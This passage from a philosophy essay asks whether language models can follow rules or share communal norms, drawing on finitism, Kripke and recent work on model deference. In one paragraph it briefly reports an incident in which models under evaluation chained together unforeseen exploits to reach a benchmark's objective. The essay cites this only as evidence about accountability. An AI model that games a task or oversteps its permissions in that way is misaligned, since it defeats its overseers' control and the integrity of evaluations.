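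But Lyre denied that chess programs play chess, which is hard to reconcile with this criterion, since people had been including such programs in their chess for decades as opponents and coaches. The comparison with children also has limits. A child gains a larger place in the community partly because she changes, but people can include a model more and more without the model changing, as the museum did with its old file. Lyre thinks that models gain social grounding as they become more useful, but usefulness cannot be enough, because people use dictionaries to settle arguments about words without regarding them as speakers.

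Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. Speakers respond to norms when they keep track of a conversation, adjust to correction and repair misunderstandings. They own norms when they treat their claims as commitments for which others may hold them to account. When a language model names Paris as the capital of France, the user can infer that Lyon is not the capital, and if she objects, the model can adjust its answer, which a dictionary cannot do. Leighton concludes that language models are already "norm-sensitive" participants in linguistic practice, although they are not responsible agents.

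Leighton thinks that most parties to this debate agree about what models do but disagree about how to interpret it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) likewise traces the disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. A finitist would add that all the exemplars of "following a rule" are human, so people have to judge whether a language model is similar enough to those exemplars in the respects that matter. Nobody has yet had to make this judgement about a born Crusoe, but people make it about models every day, usually without noticing, when they say that a model misunderstood a question or broke the rules of a game.

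Fenoglio regards talk of models misunderstanding questions as a category mistake, which means treating something as if it belonged to a different logical kind. This is hard to reconcile with finitism. If categories have only the boundaries that people maintain, and everybody keeps talking this way, it will eventually be correct to do so.

### Whose acceptance counts?

Kusch's account of social rules requires members to have claims on one another, not just to converse. People do make claims on language models. They expect a model to spell their names correctly and complain if it does not. Claims in the other direction are rare. A user who writes "there" for "their" may welcome the model's correction, but she is unlikely to feel that she has let the model down.

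It is also doubtful whether a model can be sanctioned. A developer can retrain a model or withdraw it, but repairing a machine does not punish it. Fenoglio discusses a security incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face made public in July 2026, in which models under evaluation pursued a benchmark's objective by chaining together exploits that nobody had foreseen. People had set the objective and the permissions, and they contained the breach and answered for it. This is good evidence about who is accountable at present, but weaker evidence about who can follow a rule. A six-year-old can count correctly or incorrectly, even though her parents are accountable for the damage she causes.

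Language models do correct other speakers, on a very large scale. Fenoglio would say that these corrections are only proposals until a person accepts them, but the same is true of a colleague's corrections. Unlike a model, though, the colleague also helps to make other people's applications correct by accepting them. Suppose every language model labelled the handpan "drum" while every curator, player and shopkeeper called it a gong. We would say that the models were wrong, but if half the curators switched to "drum", we would say that the matter was open. At present a model's agreement may be evidence of how people use a word, but it does not help to make that use correct.

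This could change if the museum left its classifications to several models that checked one another, and if visitors and other museums went along with the results. The models' agreement would then determine which classifications were correct, as the curators' agreement used to, for as long as people accepted it.

Bloor's requirement that "correct" be an actor's category, an idea that rule-followers apply to themselves, is harder to assess. Models use the word about their own outputs, but perhaps only because people do. We can learn more by disputing a model's answers. Suppose a user insists that 68 + 57 is 5. If the model gives way at once, it is treating whatever seems right to the user as right. If it keeps to 125 and shows the working, but withdraws another answer when the user finds a real mistake in it, it is distinguishing in practice between what somebody believes and what is correct.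 Bloor's theory gives him little reason to ask for more, since it explains categories by how people use them. But he also says that rule-followers must be *aware* of their norms, and if that means conscious, we can't tell from conversation whether a model meets the requirement.

### Models among themselves

Models would not need anybody's permission to join a community made up only of models. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of simple artificial agents that began without a language. Each agent could observe only its own state, but the task required information about the other's. With seven signals and ten steps to communicate, the agents developed a code. Wu and Xiao also built the channel to echo signals back to the sender. The agents learned what to compare the echo with, and learned to detect and respond when it differed from the signal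 they had meant to send.

This looks a little like noticing a mistake, but the comparison is between two signals, much like Crusoe's comparison of his wall with the master pattern. Neither agent tells the other that it has used a signal wrongly. Training pushes them towards a shared code because they do badly at the task without one.

Fenoglio holds that conventions among models are only stable patterns until people adopt them. This is doubtful as a general principle, because human conventions never needed the approval of anyone outside the human community. If a group of machines taught, challenged and corrected one another, a finitist would need a reason to deny that they had standards of their own. A finitist has such a reason in the case of agents with seven signals, because nothing in their behaviour suggests that they have the ideas of correct and incorrect.

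### Acceptance for the sake of convenience

If acceptance makes an application correct, people might make almost anything correct by not overruling a model. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, describe how a model's wording could become a norm as people correct departures from it, expect it from one another, and write it into guidelines or templates. For example, teachers might borrow a model's phrases for their feedback and later put them into the marking scheme, so that a student who writes differently loses marks. Nobody needs to know where the phrases came from for this to happen. Liapis and Panagopoulos give the model no authority of its own, because only people and institutions can accept its wording.

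People often accept a model's wording with little thought. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study of peer reviews for AI conferences, which estimated that language models had altered more of the text in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in those by less confident reviewers. They also borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust, which means knowingly accepting a risk, and confidence, which means taking for granted that things will go on as usual. People who accept a model's wording because it turns up in their normal work have confidence in it, in Luhmann's sense, without ever having decided to trust it.

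A finitist must count this as real acceptance, because by Barnes's principle of cognitive laziness, people usually accept one another's applications in the same way. If the curators had left the handpan among the drums because overruling the model took too many clicks, and everyone had got used to finding it there, handpans would now be drums. Many human classifications probably began in a similar way.

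Convenience matters less where people have agreed that some further fact decides whether a label is correct. Suppose a recycling company's model labels plastic-lined cups "paper", and the staff let the label stand for months. The company sells the cups to a mill, where the plastic clogs the machines. The staff's acceptance did not make the cups paper, because everybody in this trade uses the word for what the mill can pulp.

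Deference is a bigger problem for the finitist's account of how people can be wrong. Summerfield answered McDowell that each member of a community can be mistaken by the standard of the rest, but this works only if the rest have judged for themselves. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that when many people rely on the same few models, their choices move in the same direction. Three independent checkers who each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error about one time in a thousand. If all three repeat the verdict of one model that misses one error in ten, they will all miss it one time in ten. When a bookkeeper, her manager and an auditor ask the same model whether a new roof is an improvement, what looks like three opinions is only one. As a community does this more, it becomes more like a single person for whom whatever seems right is right.

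People also find it hard to tell when this is happening. When someone adopts a model's phrase, listeners treat it as her own and give it the credit they would give her. But people can stop accepting a phrase once they notice where it came from. Liapis and Panagopoulos report that the word "delve" became markedly less common in scientific abstracts after people publicised it as typical of ChatGPT. Finitism therefore gives a community a reason to keep some judges who do not consult the model, because without them nobody could find the model wrong.

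### What if finitism is false?

If realists are right that the order "+2" settles in advance that 1002 comes after 1000, or that the nature of death settles who is dead, then collective acceptance does not make an application correct. The argument from finitism to machines would then fail at its third step. A model could still apply a concept correctly, because correctness would depend on the rule or the thing, regardless of who or what applies the word. A model that output 1002 would be right even if the whole class rejected its answer. If every doctor had pronounced a man dead and a model detected his faint heartbeat and labelled him "alive", the model would be right too.

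A realist may still ask how a model's word "dead" comes to be about death. Lyre answers that the model learned from text written by people who had contact with the world, and that it extracts some of the world's structure from that text. In one study Lyre cites, researchers reconstructed the structure of human colour space from language models that had never perceived a colour. Most people are in a similar position when they talk about Neptune, which they have read about but never seen.

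The question of rule-following would change more. If a community is not needed, then membership and sanctions do not matter, and whether a model means addition by "+" depends on facts about the model. Investigators would have to look inside it, and Kripke's sceptical problem would arise again there. Kripke pointed out that we cannot tell from a machine's physical workings which function it is supposed to compute, because machines break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. We can ask the designer of a pocket calculator which function was intended. The designers of a trained model can tell us what they hoped it would learn, but they trained it on a finite set of examples.
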